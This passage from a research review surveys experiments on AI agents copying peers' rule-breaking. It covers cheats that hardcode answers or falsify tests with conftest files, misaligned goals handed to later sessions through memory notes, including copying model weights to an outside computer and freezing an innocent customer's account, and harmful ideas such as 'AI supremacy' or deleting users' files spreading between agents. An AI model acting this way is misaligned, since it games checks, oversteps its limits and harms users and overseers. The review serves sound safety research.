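In other runs, the teammates gave no arguments. They first agreed with the rule, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. One such reversal raised the violation rate from 33% to 48%. In the main series, which had a separate baseline, the rate rose from 44% with no reversals to 98% with eight.

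This study comes from a vendor, Check Point, which has a commercial interest in showing that agents are easy to lead astray. Laurmaa identifies the model only as a leading one. The engineers adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule in roughly half of runs, so that it began with no strong tendency either way. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the 98% should therefore not be taken as typical of agents in general.

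Part of the contrast between arguments and reversals has independent support. In one of Vaid's experiments, 53 of 84 agents cheated after a chat message in which the cheater endorsed its own cheat, about the same as the 54 of 84 that cheated without the message. Agents may be suspicious of a peer's attempts to persuade them but still treat its conduct as information. Training against manipulation could have this effect, since an agent may learn to resist requests to break a rule without learning anything about peers that break it and ask for nothing.

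*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) looked at what happened to the peer afterwards. Twelve models acted as a purchasing assistant choosing among five suppliers of printer toner. The three cheapest suppliers had no environmental certificate. The cheapest of them charged $2,800, while the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200. The assistant's instructions mentioned an environmental regulation on large purchases, and choosing a certified supplier counted as compliance.

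Models that were sensitive to enforcement complied much more often when given a note that another company had been fined. When the instructions also described enforcement as weak, the note raised compliance from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash. A note that a peer had escaped an audit had a smaller, opposite effect. It significantly lowered compliance in only two of the 12 models, by 41 percentage points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok 4.1 Fast.

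Agents became more compliant when they learned that a peer's violation had led to a fine, whereas simple imitation would have made them less compliant. The consequence therefore outweighed the example. However, the agents were told of a rule but not commanded to do anything, which probably made their decisions more open to outside information than a flat prohibition would have. Each combination of model and condition also had only about 25 trials, so individual percentages are rough.

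### Permission or method

These results bear on the two explanations introduced earlier, that a peer's violation signals permission or that it supplies a method.

The evidence that a peer's violation acts as permission is strongest when the agent has nothing to learn from it. Any agent that can open a folder can open a forbidden one, and choosing a cheaper supplier takes no special technique. The coding experiments also support this explanation, because the agents usually knew how to hardcode an answer. In Vaid's teams, a third of the agents did it with nobody to copy, and a sentence about acceptance was enough to make lone agents do it. DeepSeek V4 Pro already cheated in most sessions with a silent peer, so it can't have learned much from the confession that raised its rate to 98%. Ozer and colleagues also gave each agent a different task, so no agent could copy a teammate's solution.

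What the agents wrote partly supports this reading. Among agents that cheated in that experiment, 13.7% described cheating as normal practice when the peer had confessed, compared with 3.4% when the peer stayed silent. Many called it their team's norm, although the peer had said that "everyone" did it. However, an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of its actual reasons, and in Check Point's test the agent never cited a teammate.

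Vaid therefore examined the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-8B. A probe, a simple detector trained on that activity, measured how closely the model's state resembled its state after being told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where working alone scored 0 and explicit permission scored 1, the model scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, so the effect of the label is uncertain. Both scores are clearly above zero, which suggests that seeing even an unlabelled violation affects the model somewhat as permission does.

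The main evidence that agents copy a violation because the method works is that most still copy it without signs of approval. When Vaid removed the labels from a record but left the code, copying fell only from 81 to 74 of 84 agents, and removing the sentence about acceptance reduced it to 68. Most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, though fewer than when it was marked as accepted. But if even an unlabelled violation implies permission, the method cannot account for all the copying that remained without labels.

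The anonymous snippet described earlier is better evidence that agents learn how to cheat from an example. It raised cheating among lone agents as much without a teammate's name on it as with one, so group approval cannot have been the reason. The effect was modest, which may be because of who wrote the code, since agents copied cheats written by other agents far more often than those written by the experimenters. Learning the method probably mattered more in Hu and colleagues' experiment, because writing a conftest file that falsifies test results takes knowledge that hardcoding a number does not.

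A third possibility is that some agents wrongly took the accepted cheat as evidence that the tests were right and the written instructions out of date. When Vaid added a note to the record admitting that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% with gpt-4.1 and from 61% to 32% with gpt-5.6-terra, but only from 95% to 81% with gpt-5.6-luna. If ambiguity about the task explains the drop, part of what looks like imitation of misconduct is an honest mistake about what the user wants. The note may also have reduced copying by reminding agents that the cheat was wrong.

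The number of peers may help to show whether an agent copies a violation because it seems permitted or because the agent has learned the method, since one example is enough to teach a method but may not be enough to suggest permission. In Vaid's coding problems, a single accepted cheat had nearly the full effect. In Check Point's folder test, where there was no method to learn, one reversal added 15 percentage points and eight added 54. These results are only loosely comparable because the models, rules and baselines differed, and an official "accepted" label may carry as much authority as several peers.

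A cleaner test would use one task to separate the effect of apparent permission from the effect of learning the method. Some agents would learn that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, but would not see the code. Others would find the same code in a technical manual that did not mention anyone having used it. An increase in cheating in only the first group would point to permission, while an increase in only the second would point to method.

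## Whether language models copy similar models more

Language models follow some peers more readily than others, even when all the peers give the same answer. But the best-controlled experiments change only the peer's label or description, and they measure wrong answers to test questions rather than rule-breaking. In comparisons of peers that really ran on different models, sharing a model has not clearly made copying more likely.

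### The same wrong answer from different groups

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) isolated the effect of a peer's identity by keeping the peers' answers fixed and changing only who the peers appeared to be. It tested 12 open models on nine sets of questions, including line-length comparisons, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model saw answers from seven peers, all choosing the same wrong option. The researchers counted how often the model switched from the answer it had reached alone to the peers' answer.

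This happened in 13.3% of cases when nobody had mentioned groups. The researchers then told the model which group it belonged to and labelled each peer's answer with a group. They tried three pairs of groups: blue and green (with no explanation of the division), AI assistants and humans, and the model's own family and GPT models.

| Groups | Followed own group | Followed other group |
|---|---|---|
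| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The average gap between the two columns is 9.1 percentage points. Compared with unlabelled peers, models followed their own group about 3.5 points more and the other group about 5.6 points less. If that holds elsewhere, giving every agent in a team the same label would increase copying only slightly, while dividing the team into two labelled groups would reduce copying between the groups.

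The evidence that models follow their own family more is limited. Ten of the 12 models followed peers labelled as their own family more than unlabelled peers, but the average increase was not statistically significant. It becomes significant if Llama-3.2-3B is excluded. That model followed unlabelled peers unusually often (40.8% of the time) and became less compliant under every label, but excluding a model after seeing the results is a weak basis for a conclusion. The other family was always GPT, so models may have been reacting to what they had learned about GPT models in particular.

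More importantly, a meaningless colour label had at least as much effect as a model-family label. The researchers had scripted all the answers, so a peer labelled as a relative did not actually share the tested model's weights or habits. The experiment is therefore evidence that models respond to group labels, but it did not test whether they respond to underlying similarity.

People show the same pattern much more strongly. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, from which Soffer and colleagues adapted their design, people adopted an obviously wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from their own group, 8% when it came from another group and 32% when there were no groups.

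A single person who gives the right answer usually makes it much easier for others to resist a mistaken majority. But when Soffer and colleagues added one correct peer from the same group as the majority, the language models behaved almost as before. When the correct peer came from the opposite group to the majority, the models followed their own group's mistakes more often (21.4% of cases, up from 16.7%) and outsiders' mistakes less often (5.2%, down from 7.6%).

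Most of these effects faded when the models reasoned step by step before answering. With reasoning, they followed unlabelled peers in 6.7% of cases, their own group in 8.1% and the other group in 5.6%, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 9.1 points to 2.5. Only the blue and green labels still made a significant difference. Agents that work on long tasks usually reason before they act, so the smaller figures are probably the better guide to their behaviour.

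A peer's apparent credentials mattered more than its group membership. Models followed peers labelled as safety-aligned in 19.6% of cases and peers labelled as not safety-aligned in 6.2%. Similarity cannot explain this 13-point gap, because nobody had told the models which label applied to them. The gap suggests another explanation for the family result, which is that a model might follow its own family because it assumes that family is reliable.

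### Similar personas

In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) used personas, short descriptions of invented people, to vary how similar models were to their peers. A model might play a software engineer who values logical reasoning, with a data scientist as a similar peer and an artist as a dissimilar one. In the most direct test, a single peer gave a wrong answer, and the researchers changed only that peer's persona. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 38.3% of cases when the persona was similar and 30.8% when it was dissimilar. The similar persona had more influence in all 18 combinations of three models and six question sets, by 2 to 12 percentage points.

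In another test, two peers gave different wrong answers at the same time. As the personas moved further apart, GPT-4o's preference for the similar peer on MMLU-Pro grew from 4 points to 21. Hiding the personas brought the preference close to zero. Across 57 school and university subjects, models favoured the similar peer most in the subjects they found hardest, as one would expect if they rely on cues of similarity when unsure.

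The preference helped when the similar peer was right. With the most contrasting personas, GPT-4o answered 87% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly when only the similar peer had the right answer, but 58% when only the dissimilar peer did. When both peers were wrong, it answered 53% correctly. Similarity can therefore help spread correct information as well as mistakes.

This may not tell us much about agents doing ordinary work. A model told to play an engineer may be portraying how an engineer would treat an artist's opinion, whereas programming agents usually have no made-up biographies. The models were also told to answer without reasoning, the condition in which Soffer and colleagues found the largest effects. Two of the three models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, date from 2024.

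Soffer and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results. In a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, models agreed more often with peers that had matching personas. In one by Bellina and colleagues, models yielded more often to a majority from their own arbitrary group.

Labels could matter less for violations than for wrong answers. A model has no reason to adopt a bare wrong answer except trust in whoever gave it, but a cheat that passes a broken test comes with evidence that it works, whoever wrote it. This may be why attributing a working snippet to a teammate made no difference in Vaid's experiment. Labels could matter more for violations that depend on something an agent cannot check for itself, such as a peer's claim that a restriction no longer applies.

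### Who wrote the cheat

Vaid tested the question more directly by varying who wrote an actual cheat. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, compared with 11 of 84 for cheats written by the experimenters. All the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and the agent-written code came from earlier runs of that model.

The gap of 44 percentage points is far too large to be chance. A tendency of models to copy their own kind could explain it, but the two sources also wrote different code, and the agents' code may have been easier to reuse, or less obviously a cheat, for any reader. The result also can't distinguish a preference for the reader's own model from a preference for AI-written code in general, because no other AI model wrote any of the cheats.

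Another comparison in the same experiment suggests the opposite. All 84 agents copied a cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's, but 72 of 84 did when it presented the identical code as the agent's own earlier attempt. If similarity were all that mattered, the agent's own attempt should have been at least as influential. However, a teammate's accepted cheat also shows that someone else on the team works this way, which could outweigh any effect of similarity.

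An experiment needs at least two authors and two readers to isolate the effect of sharing a model. Suppose two models, A and B, each write some cheats, and agents running on each model read all the cheats without names attached.

| | Copies A's cheats | Copies B's cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running on A | 60% | 40% |
| Agents running on B | 50% | 30% |

Agents running on A and agents running on B both copy A's cheats 20 points more often than B's, so A's cheats are easier to copy. If similarity mattered, A's advantage would be smaller, or would reverse, among agents running on B. Testing only the agents running on A would make it look as if they prefer their own model's work.

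The experiment by Hu and colleagues allows a rough version of this test. They built two cheating models, one from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and one from Gemma-3-12B. Some of the agents that read the resulting code ran on an ordinary version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. These agents copied cheats from the Qwen-based cheating model at most 0.6% of the time, while agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from the same model up to 84.9% of the time. A shared origin was clearly not enough to produce copying, but it may have had some effect that the test could not detect, because a small model may be unable to recognise or reproduce the cheats.

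After seeing ten examples, Qwen3-235B, a larger Qwen model that could reproduce the behaviour, copied the Qwen-based source 25 points more often than the Gemma-based one. But Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are not Qwen models, also copied the Qwen-based source more often, by 66 and 62 points. The Qwen-based source mainly used the conftest trick, which most of the models shown the examples were more likely to copy, so family resemblance isn't needed to explain why Qwen3-235B copied that source more.

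Results were similar for code that Gemini 3.1 Pro agents had reworked over several steps. Among agents whose first attempt had failed, those running on Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 59% of cases after reading three examples, compared with 65% for Qwen3-235B and 91% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The model that had reworked the code was not the most likely to copy it, although its rate varied a lot between runs.

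Hu and colleagues also tested whether cheating could pass between agents with different roles, by having the cheating models write plans that other agents turned into code. When the Qwen-based model was the planner, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 6.4% of problems at its first attempt, compared with 51.5% after reading three submissions from that model acting as a fellow programmer. Llama-3.3-70B cheated on 16.0% of problems with the planner but on none after reading the submissions. Neither model cheated at its first attempt with an honest planner.

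Sharing a role therefore had no consistent effect. Even a consistent difference would have been hard to interpret, because a plan, unlike a code sample, explains the trick in words, which may help weaker models, and the programmer's job is to carry out the plan.

### Favouring a peer is not the same as copying it

Researchers have also studied whether models prefer text that resembles their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models acting as evaluators recognise and favour their own output. Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that models had a broader bias towards text written by language models. G. and Lindsey reported in 2026 that models recognise and react to text they have generated.

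A language model that rates its own summary above another model's is judging a text rather than imitating behaviour. Such preferences are nevertheless often cited as evidence that models will follow similar models. The model may prefer its own summary without recognising who wrote it. The standards that guide a model's writing probably also guide its judgement, so its own work will tend to meet them.

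A preference can still increase copying indirectly, by changing what other agents see. Suppose two models each produce five submissions, and an agent chooses five of the ten for a shared record. If it picks four from its own model and one from the other, readers who ignore authorship will see four times as many methods from the agent's model, and will probably copy that model more often. In the team's logs, this would look like similarity-based imitation, although the only bias was in the selection.

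Hu and colleagues found that an agent favoured another without copying it, although similarity played no part. The agent assigned programming tasks to four others and could see their past submissions and how often they had passed the tests. On several models, it gave more work to the programmer that had learned to cheat than to an honest version of the same programmer, but did not adopt the cheat itself. If the team shares its submissions, assigning more work to the cheating programmer means the other agents see more cheats.

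### Traits that pass through training

Resemblance has a much clearer effect when developers train one model on another's output. In the subliminal learning experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a student model trained on lists of numbers its teacher had generated picked up the teacher's preference for owls. Both models started from the same base model.

A toy model with two weights shows how training on numbers can transfer a liking for owls. Suppose the model's output on number tasks is w₁ + w₂, its liking for owls is w₁, and both weights start at 0 in the teacher and the student. Training the teacher to like owls raises its w₁ to 1, which also raises its output on number tasks from 0 to 1. The student then learns to match that output. Standard training adjusts the student's two weights equally, because each contributes equally to the error, and stops when w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. The student now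 matches the teacher on numbers and has half its liking for owls, without having seen any data about animals.

Now suppose the student is a different model, in which number tasks depend on w₂ + w₃ and the liking for owls still depends on w₁. It can match the teacher's numbers perfectly while w₁ stays at 0. The student picks up the trait from the data only if its weights connect numbers to owls in the same way as the teacher's.

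Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's output, on any subject, either moves the student towards what the teacher learned or has no effect on it. The proof does not establish how strong the effect will be over a full training run, so experiments are needed to measure it. In the experiments, transfer largely depended on a shared base model, although later work found exceptions.

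In subliminal learning, the student picks up the teacher's traits without identifying the teacher as similar or deciding to trust it. Traits can therefore pass between two models because the models are alike, even if neither would favour the other as a peer.

### A hidden preference in a chain of agents

*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether something similar can happen through messages, without training. It built on a 2025 finding by Zur and colleagues that a prompt about an apparently unrelated number can change a model's preferences. For example, telling Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to love the number 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

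The researchers arranged six agents running on this model in a chain, with each agent sending a message to the next. They told the first agent to love a certain number and to spread that love, and gave the others ordinary instructions. They then asked every agent for its favourite animal. They discarded conversations that mentioned the target animal, which made up fewer than 1% of the total. To check whether talking about numbers was enough to change the answers, they repeated the experiment with ten random numbers.

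The effect weakened along the chain. On average, numbers associated with lions made the first agent name lions 20 times as often as random numbers did. The ratio was 6.3 for the second agent and 5.0, 3.3, 2.0 and 2.1 for the third through sixth. The best numbers still had a significant effect on the fourth agent for six of the ten animals tested, on the fifth for five and on the sixth for three. Sending replies back up the chain made no clear difference.

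The effect at the end of the chain was smaller than these ratios make it sound. With the most effective number, the sixth agent named lions 9.4 times as often as a baseline agent that had not taken part in any conversation, while the first agent named them 1,386 times as often. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the baseline rate must have been below about 0.07%, which means the sixth agent named lions in less than 0.7% of its answers.

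The researchers also looked for numbers that made the model more accurate ("truthful" numbers) or less accurate ("deceitful" numbers) on 684 questions about common misconceptions. They tested ten of each kind in a chain of three agents. The first agent's average accuracy was 71.8% with the truthful numbers and 70.8% with the deceitful ones. The corresponding figures were 73.8% and 73.2% for the second agent, and 74.2% and 73.8% for the third. The differences are statistically significant, but the third agent's amounts to only about three questions.

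An agent with ordinary instructions and no conversation scored 78.7%, so even the "truthful" numbers were associated with lower accuracy. Most of the drop came from having an odd conversation about a number, whichever number it was. This result is weak evidence that harmful behaviour can spread unseen, but it shows that a slight bias can reach an agent that never had contact with its source.

Weckbecker and colleagues expect that the hidden preference will not pass between different models, because each model associates different animals with different numbers. An agent running on another model might pick up its neighbour's preference for 613 without coming to prefer lions. This is plausible but untested, because no chain in the experiment combined different models. Chains that ran entirely on Llama-3.1-8B showed similar effects, so more than one model is susceptible.

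If this is right, similarity would affect how a message influences the model that reads it, but not which agents that model chooses to copy. The agents openly pass on a preference for a number, and a preference for an animal spreads with it only if the next model also associates that number with that animal. A team of agents running on several different models would then be less exposed to this kind of transfer, even if its agents followed all peers equally.

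### An agent and its own later sessions

An agent's most similar peer is a later session of the same model. The earlier session can influence the later one by leaving notes in a persistent memory, which the software loads into every new session. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether a misaligned agent could pass on a goal this way when it had no chance to act on the goal itself.

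Each trial had two sessions. In the first, the agent had instructions that made it misaligned, but it lacked the tool or permission it needed to pursue its goal. The second session had normal instructions, an unrelated task, the missing tool or permission, and the first agent's notes. The researchers counted a success only if the notes carried the goal and the second session acted on it. The 20 scenarios ranged from rewording a user's email without permission to copying a model's weights to an outside computer.

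In one scenario, the agent worked at a bank's fraud desk, where the file showed that a flagged customer was innocent. When both sessions had normal instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro never froze the customer's account in eight runs. When the first session had misaligned instructions, the model froze the account in the second session in seven of eight runs.

When the first agent's instructions stated the goal outright, the later session adopted it and acted on it in 58% of runs across ten models, ranging from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a second condition, the instructions described only what the agent valued, for example that its continued operation was essential to its users, and did not tell it to pursue a harmful goal or leave notes. The rate was then 18%, ranging from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Obviously harmful goals passed on less often than subtler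 ones. In matched trials where the first agent had normal instructions, no model pursued the goal.

The researchers searched automatically for instructions that would produce the behaviour in each scenario, then measured how reliably the best ones worked. The percentages therefore show that such transmission is possible and can be reliable under favourable conditions. They are not estimates of how often it would happen in agents that companies use.

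The same model usually played both parts, so these results alone cannot show whether the resemblance helped. Das and colleagues also gave one model's notes to another. In 12 combinations of models and scenarios, the later session acted on the goal more often after inheriting notes from another model than from its own. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol copied the model's weights to the outside computer in one of eight runs after inheriting notes from GPT-5.6 Sol, and in five of eight after inheriting notes from GPT-5 Mini.

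The researchers attribute this to some models being more likely than others to write the goal down. In most of these combinations, the later session almost always acted on the goal when the researchers put a note directly in its memory. An organisation that replaces its agents' model but keeps their memory could therefore carry a misaligned goal over to the new model, even if the new model would rarely pass on such a goal itself.

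Acting on such notes also differs from imitation in the sense used so far, because the later session followed a recorded goal or instruction and never saw anyone carry out the action. It may have trusted the note because the note appeared in its own memory, regardless of which model wrote it. Presenting the same note as a message from another agent would test this. In Vaid's experiment, agents were somewhat less likely to copy a cheat when it was presented as their own work. An agent's trust in its own records may therefore depend on whether they contain code to reuse or a task to complete.

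Later sessions did not always follow the notes they inherited. Das and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and scenario, running up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two parts of a trial. In eight of the combinations, these sessions added many notes. The original goal remained almost fully effective in five of the eight but became less effective in the three with the most harmful goals. In one of those three, the eleventh session added a warning to the memory that the instruction was malicious and that nobody should follow it. That session ran on the same model as the session that had written the original note.

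## Simulated societies of language-model agents

In a simulated society, researchers let many language-model agents respond to one another over many rounds and record the outcome. The agents tend to follow the majority, and a group can settle on a position that most of its members would reject if opinion were evenly divided. There is less evidence on how similarity between agents affects this, because most of these simulations use the same model for every agent.

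### A rule for following the majority

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of 50 agents, each supporting one of two opinions, such as "cats" or "dogs". At each step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' opinions, and asked which opinion it would support. The agents had no memory and did not see their own previous answers. They got new random names at every step, so they could not recognise each other.

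The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political. They described the state of a group by a number m, the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. If 40 of 50 agents support the first, m is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion fitted the same formula:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

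The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1 as the majority for the first opinion grows. The number β measures conformity, or how sharply the agent responds to the majority. An agent with a β of 0 chooses at random. The number h is the model's leaning, positive when the model favours the first opinion. This leaning has the same effect as a change in the majority, so an agent with h = 0.2 responds to an evenly divided group as an agent with no leaning responds to a 60–40 majority.

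Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, the agent picks the opinion it leans towards 69% of the time. If 90% of its peers hold the other opinion, m is −0.8 and this falls to 8%.

### When a group gets stuck

Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the other atoms and with an outside field. De Marzo and colleagues applied that theory to work out when a group can stay stuck on an option that its members lean against.

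An agent chooses the first opinion with probability P and the second with probability 1 − P. If the first opinion counts as +1 and the second as −1, the agent's average choice is P − (1 − P), which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. Apart from random fluctuations, the group stops moving when this average equals the current state of the group:

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

If h is positive, the group can still get stuck at a negative m that solves the equation, provided the group returns to it after a small disturbance. On a graph, the solutions are the points where the curve y = tanh[β(m + h)] crosses the diagonal line y = m. If conformity is strong and the leaning weak, there are two crossings at negative m. The lower one is the stuck state, and the upper one is the threshold m must pass for the group to escape. As h grows, the curve shifts and the two crossings move closer until they merge and disappear.

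At the moment they merge, the curve just touches the diagonal, so its slope there is 1. The slope at any crossing is β(1 − m²). Setting this to 1 gives the size of m at which the crossings merge:

m* = √(1 − 1/β).

Putting m = −m* into the equation and solving for h gives the strongest leaning against which a group can still get stuck:

h_c = m* − artanh(m*)/β,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. If β is 1 or less, the curve is never steep enough to create a stuck state, and the group always returns to the side it leans towards.

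For β = 2, m* is √0.5 = 0.707 and artanh(m*) is 0.881, so h_c is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A group with h = 0.2 can therefore get stuck at m = −0.87, where only about 6% of the agents support the opinion that all of them lean towards. The threshold is m = −0.43, so the group tends to get stuck if more than about 72% of its members start on the wrong side. A group with h = 0.3 recovers even if every agent starts on the wrong side.

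In the experiments, some groups returned to the position their model favoured and others settled against it. Agents running on Gemma 3 27B favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", and evenly divided groups always settled on it. When 70% of agents started on the other side, some groups returned to self-identification and others did not. When 90% did, almost every group settled on biological sex classification. Gemma groups always settled on "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", whatever the starting split, and groups running on Llama 3.1 8B always returned to the position their model favoured on the gender question.

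The researchers then tested the boundary on 20 random pairs for each model, with 95% of the agents starting on the wrong side. The boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed stuck from those that recovered. By this measure, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. The formula held for five wordings of the instructions and for groups of 20 to 500 agents, although changing the wording could move a particular pair across the boundary.

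De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck state "collective misalignment", meaning only that the group's position differs from its members' leaning. A group of agents that lean towards cats but settle on dogs would count. If a model leaned towards something harmful, the "misaligned" state could be the better one. The researchers' warning that such groups would depart from human values goes beyond their evidence, because they did not measure human values and many of their pairs, such as capitalism and socialism, have no agreed right answer. The agents also stated opinions but never acted on them.

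### Stubborn agents

De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents, which support one opinion whatever the others do. With z stubborn agents for every ordinary agent, all supporting the second opinion, the majority that ordinary agents see falls from m to (m − z)/(1 + z). In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.2, the group can no longer settle on its favoured opinion once z exceeds about 0.40, so about 20 stubborn agents would tip 50 ordinary ones.

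After the stubborn agents leave, each ordinary agent still reads a list on which nearly everyone supports the second opinion. It therefore supports that opinion too, and the group keeps that opinion even if no agent remembers the stubborn ones. Removing the agents that started a behaviour may therefore not be enough to end it.

In this example, the group would be much easier to tip back. By the same calculation, three stubborn agents supporting the favoured opinion would be enough, because a leaning of 0.2 is close to the limit of 0.27. With no leaning, tipping the group in either direction would take about ten stubborn agents.

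In one experiment, researchers added 35 stubborn agents to 50 Gemma agents on the gender question and later withdrew them. The group stayed on the side the stubborn agents had pushed it to. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents moved the group only while they were present. The tipping points observed across models and pairs closely matched the theory, and in some cases stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the group were enough to tip it. Agents respond to the majority they see, so a small minority could have the same effect by posting more often than everyone else.

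### Conventions and group size

Agents in a working team rarely see a full list of everyone's opinions. Agents in the naming game similarly know only what happened in their own recent meetings. They meet in pairs, each picks a word, and both gain if the words match.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that groups of language-model agents playing this game can agree on a single word without central coordination. Some groups consistently favoured one word even though individual agents showed no preference. They also found that a committed minority, whose members always use the same alternative word, could overturn an established convention. These committed agents play the same role as De Marzo and colleagues' stubborn agents.

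*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines how the outcome depends on the number of agents. The agents chose between two words, such as "her" and "his", and remembered their last five meetings. They gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. To simulate large groups with less compute, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

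In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. A reversal is possible because an agent makes its first choice with an empty memory and later choices with a record of past meetings. It may favour one word at the start but the other once its record is mixed. For example, single agents running on Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

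Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and essentially all with 1,000. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but they tend to cancel out in a large one, where a slight but consistent bias towards one word determines the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

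A test on a single agent or a small team can give the wrong impression of how a large group will behave. Models that behave alike when tested individually can also behave differently in groups. All four models had nearly the same individual tendency on "her" and "his", but two produced groups that settled on "her" and the other two produced groups that settled on "his".

Flint and colleagues also use "misalignment" to mean a gap between individual and group preferences, which they say does not directly correspond to misalignment with human values. They told the model to predict, as an outside observer, what a player would choose, so its choices may differ from those of an agent doing its own work.

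### Ideas that instruct agents to spread them

The agents in these games were not trying to influence anyone. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that come with a drive to pass them on. These ideas spread mostly through persuasion and instruction rather than imitation, because a peer tells the agent what to believe or do, but the study tests whether something harmful can travel through several agents in turn.

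In the first setting, six agents shared a programming project. One agent's instructions gave it an ideology to spread, and it could act only by messaging the others. The other five had ordinary instructions. An agent counted as converted only if its private notes clearly advocated the ideology at the end. The researchers had used another language model to rewrite the first agent's instructions over several generations, keeping the versions that spread the ideology best, so the results show what is possible with deliberate effort.

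The "AI supremacy" ideology, which calls for AI systems to dominate people, spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Milder ideas, such as a passion for protecting whales, spread more widely. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents started planning software to translate whale sounds. Converted Gemini agents sometimes wrote scripts to keep the AI supremacy ideology in place, although truly harmful actions were rare. Few agents converted when the first agent could reach the team only through one intermediary.

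In the second setting, a chain, two agents exchanged messages for up to ten turns each and then lost their conversation history, so an idea survived only if the newly converted agent had written it into its files. That agent then met a new one. If each meeting converts a new agent with probability p, the idea spreads when agents meet more than 1/p others on average.

The ideas often changed as agents retold them in their own words. An argument for American dominance turned into a document about the computers the agents ran on, and a case for AI rights became a general appeal to treat other minds as real. The altered versions spread just as well. Counting converted agents could therefore suggest that an ideology had spread successfully when little of the original was left. The ideas that survived intact usually included instructions to copy the text word for word.

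Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested messages that asked agents to create a text file promoting a cryptocurrency, secretly alter a programming tool, delete a user's files, or install software from an unknown source. All four actions spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The conversion rate depended heavily on where an agent stored the message. Agents that stored it in the file containing their standing instructions converted 55% of the agents they met, so two meetings each would be enough for the number of converted agents to grow. Agents that stored it in other files often failed to bring it up at all and converted only 17%, so growth would take about six meetings each.

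Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones because an agent has to act against its safety training to adopt them. Every attempt to evolve an AI supremacy message that worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 failed. But this protection depends on the agent recognising the harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents deleted users' files when a message described this as tidying up a shared computer.

A model could resist one kind of message and still accept another. GPT-5.4 rejected AI supremacy in the programming team but was about as susceptible to the action messages as Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted both, and its agents warned their peers instead. Agents with tasks to do were less likely to pass a message on, often because they forgot. A short warning in an agent's instructions blocked almost all spread.

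### How far to trust the simulations

Researchers often use simulated societies to draw conclusions about people, but many of these studies are poorly designed. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 576 simulation studies against six requirements. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another and keep a memory. The instructions should not steer the agents towards the result, the agents should not be able to guess the purpose of the experiment, and the researchers should compare results with data on real people. In the audit, 91% of the studies failed to meet at least one requirement.

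When the auditors gave six recent models the instructions from conformity studies, the models identified what the experiment was about in 84% of cases. A model that recognises a famous experiment may reproduce its well-known result even if it would behave differently in deployment.

The auditors also repeated an experiment that had shown a model how many peers chose each answer, this time making the model infer its peers' views from a discussion. The model then conformed to the majority significantly less, and in some set-ups the effect disappeared. De Marzo and colleagues gave their agents an explicit list of opinions, so their figures for conformity may be too high for agents that learn one another's views through conversation. The figures should apply better where agents see votes or a record of which solutions a team has accepted.

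Some of the audit's requirements don't matter when the subject is AI agents themselves. For example, the audit treats a group of identical models as a flaw because human groups are varied, but a uniform group of AI agents is realistic because companies do run teams of agents on one model.

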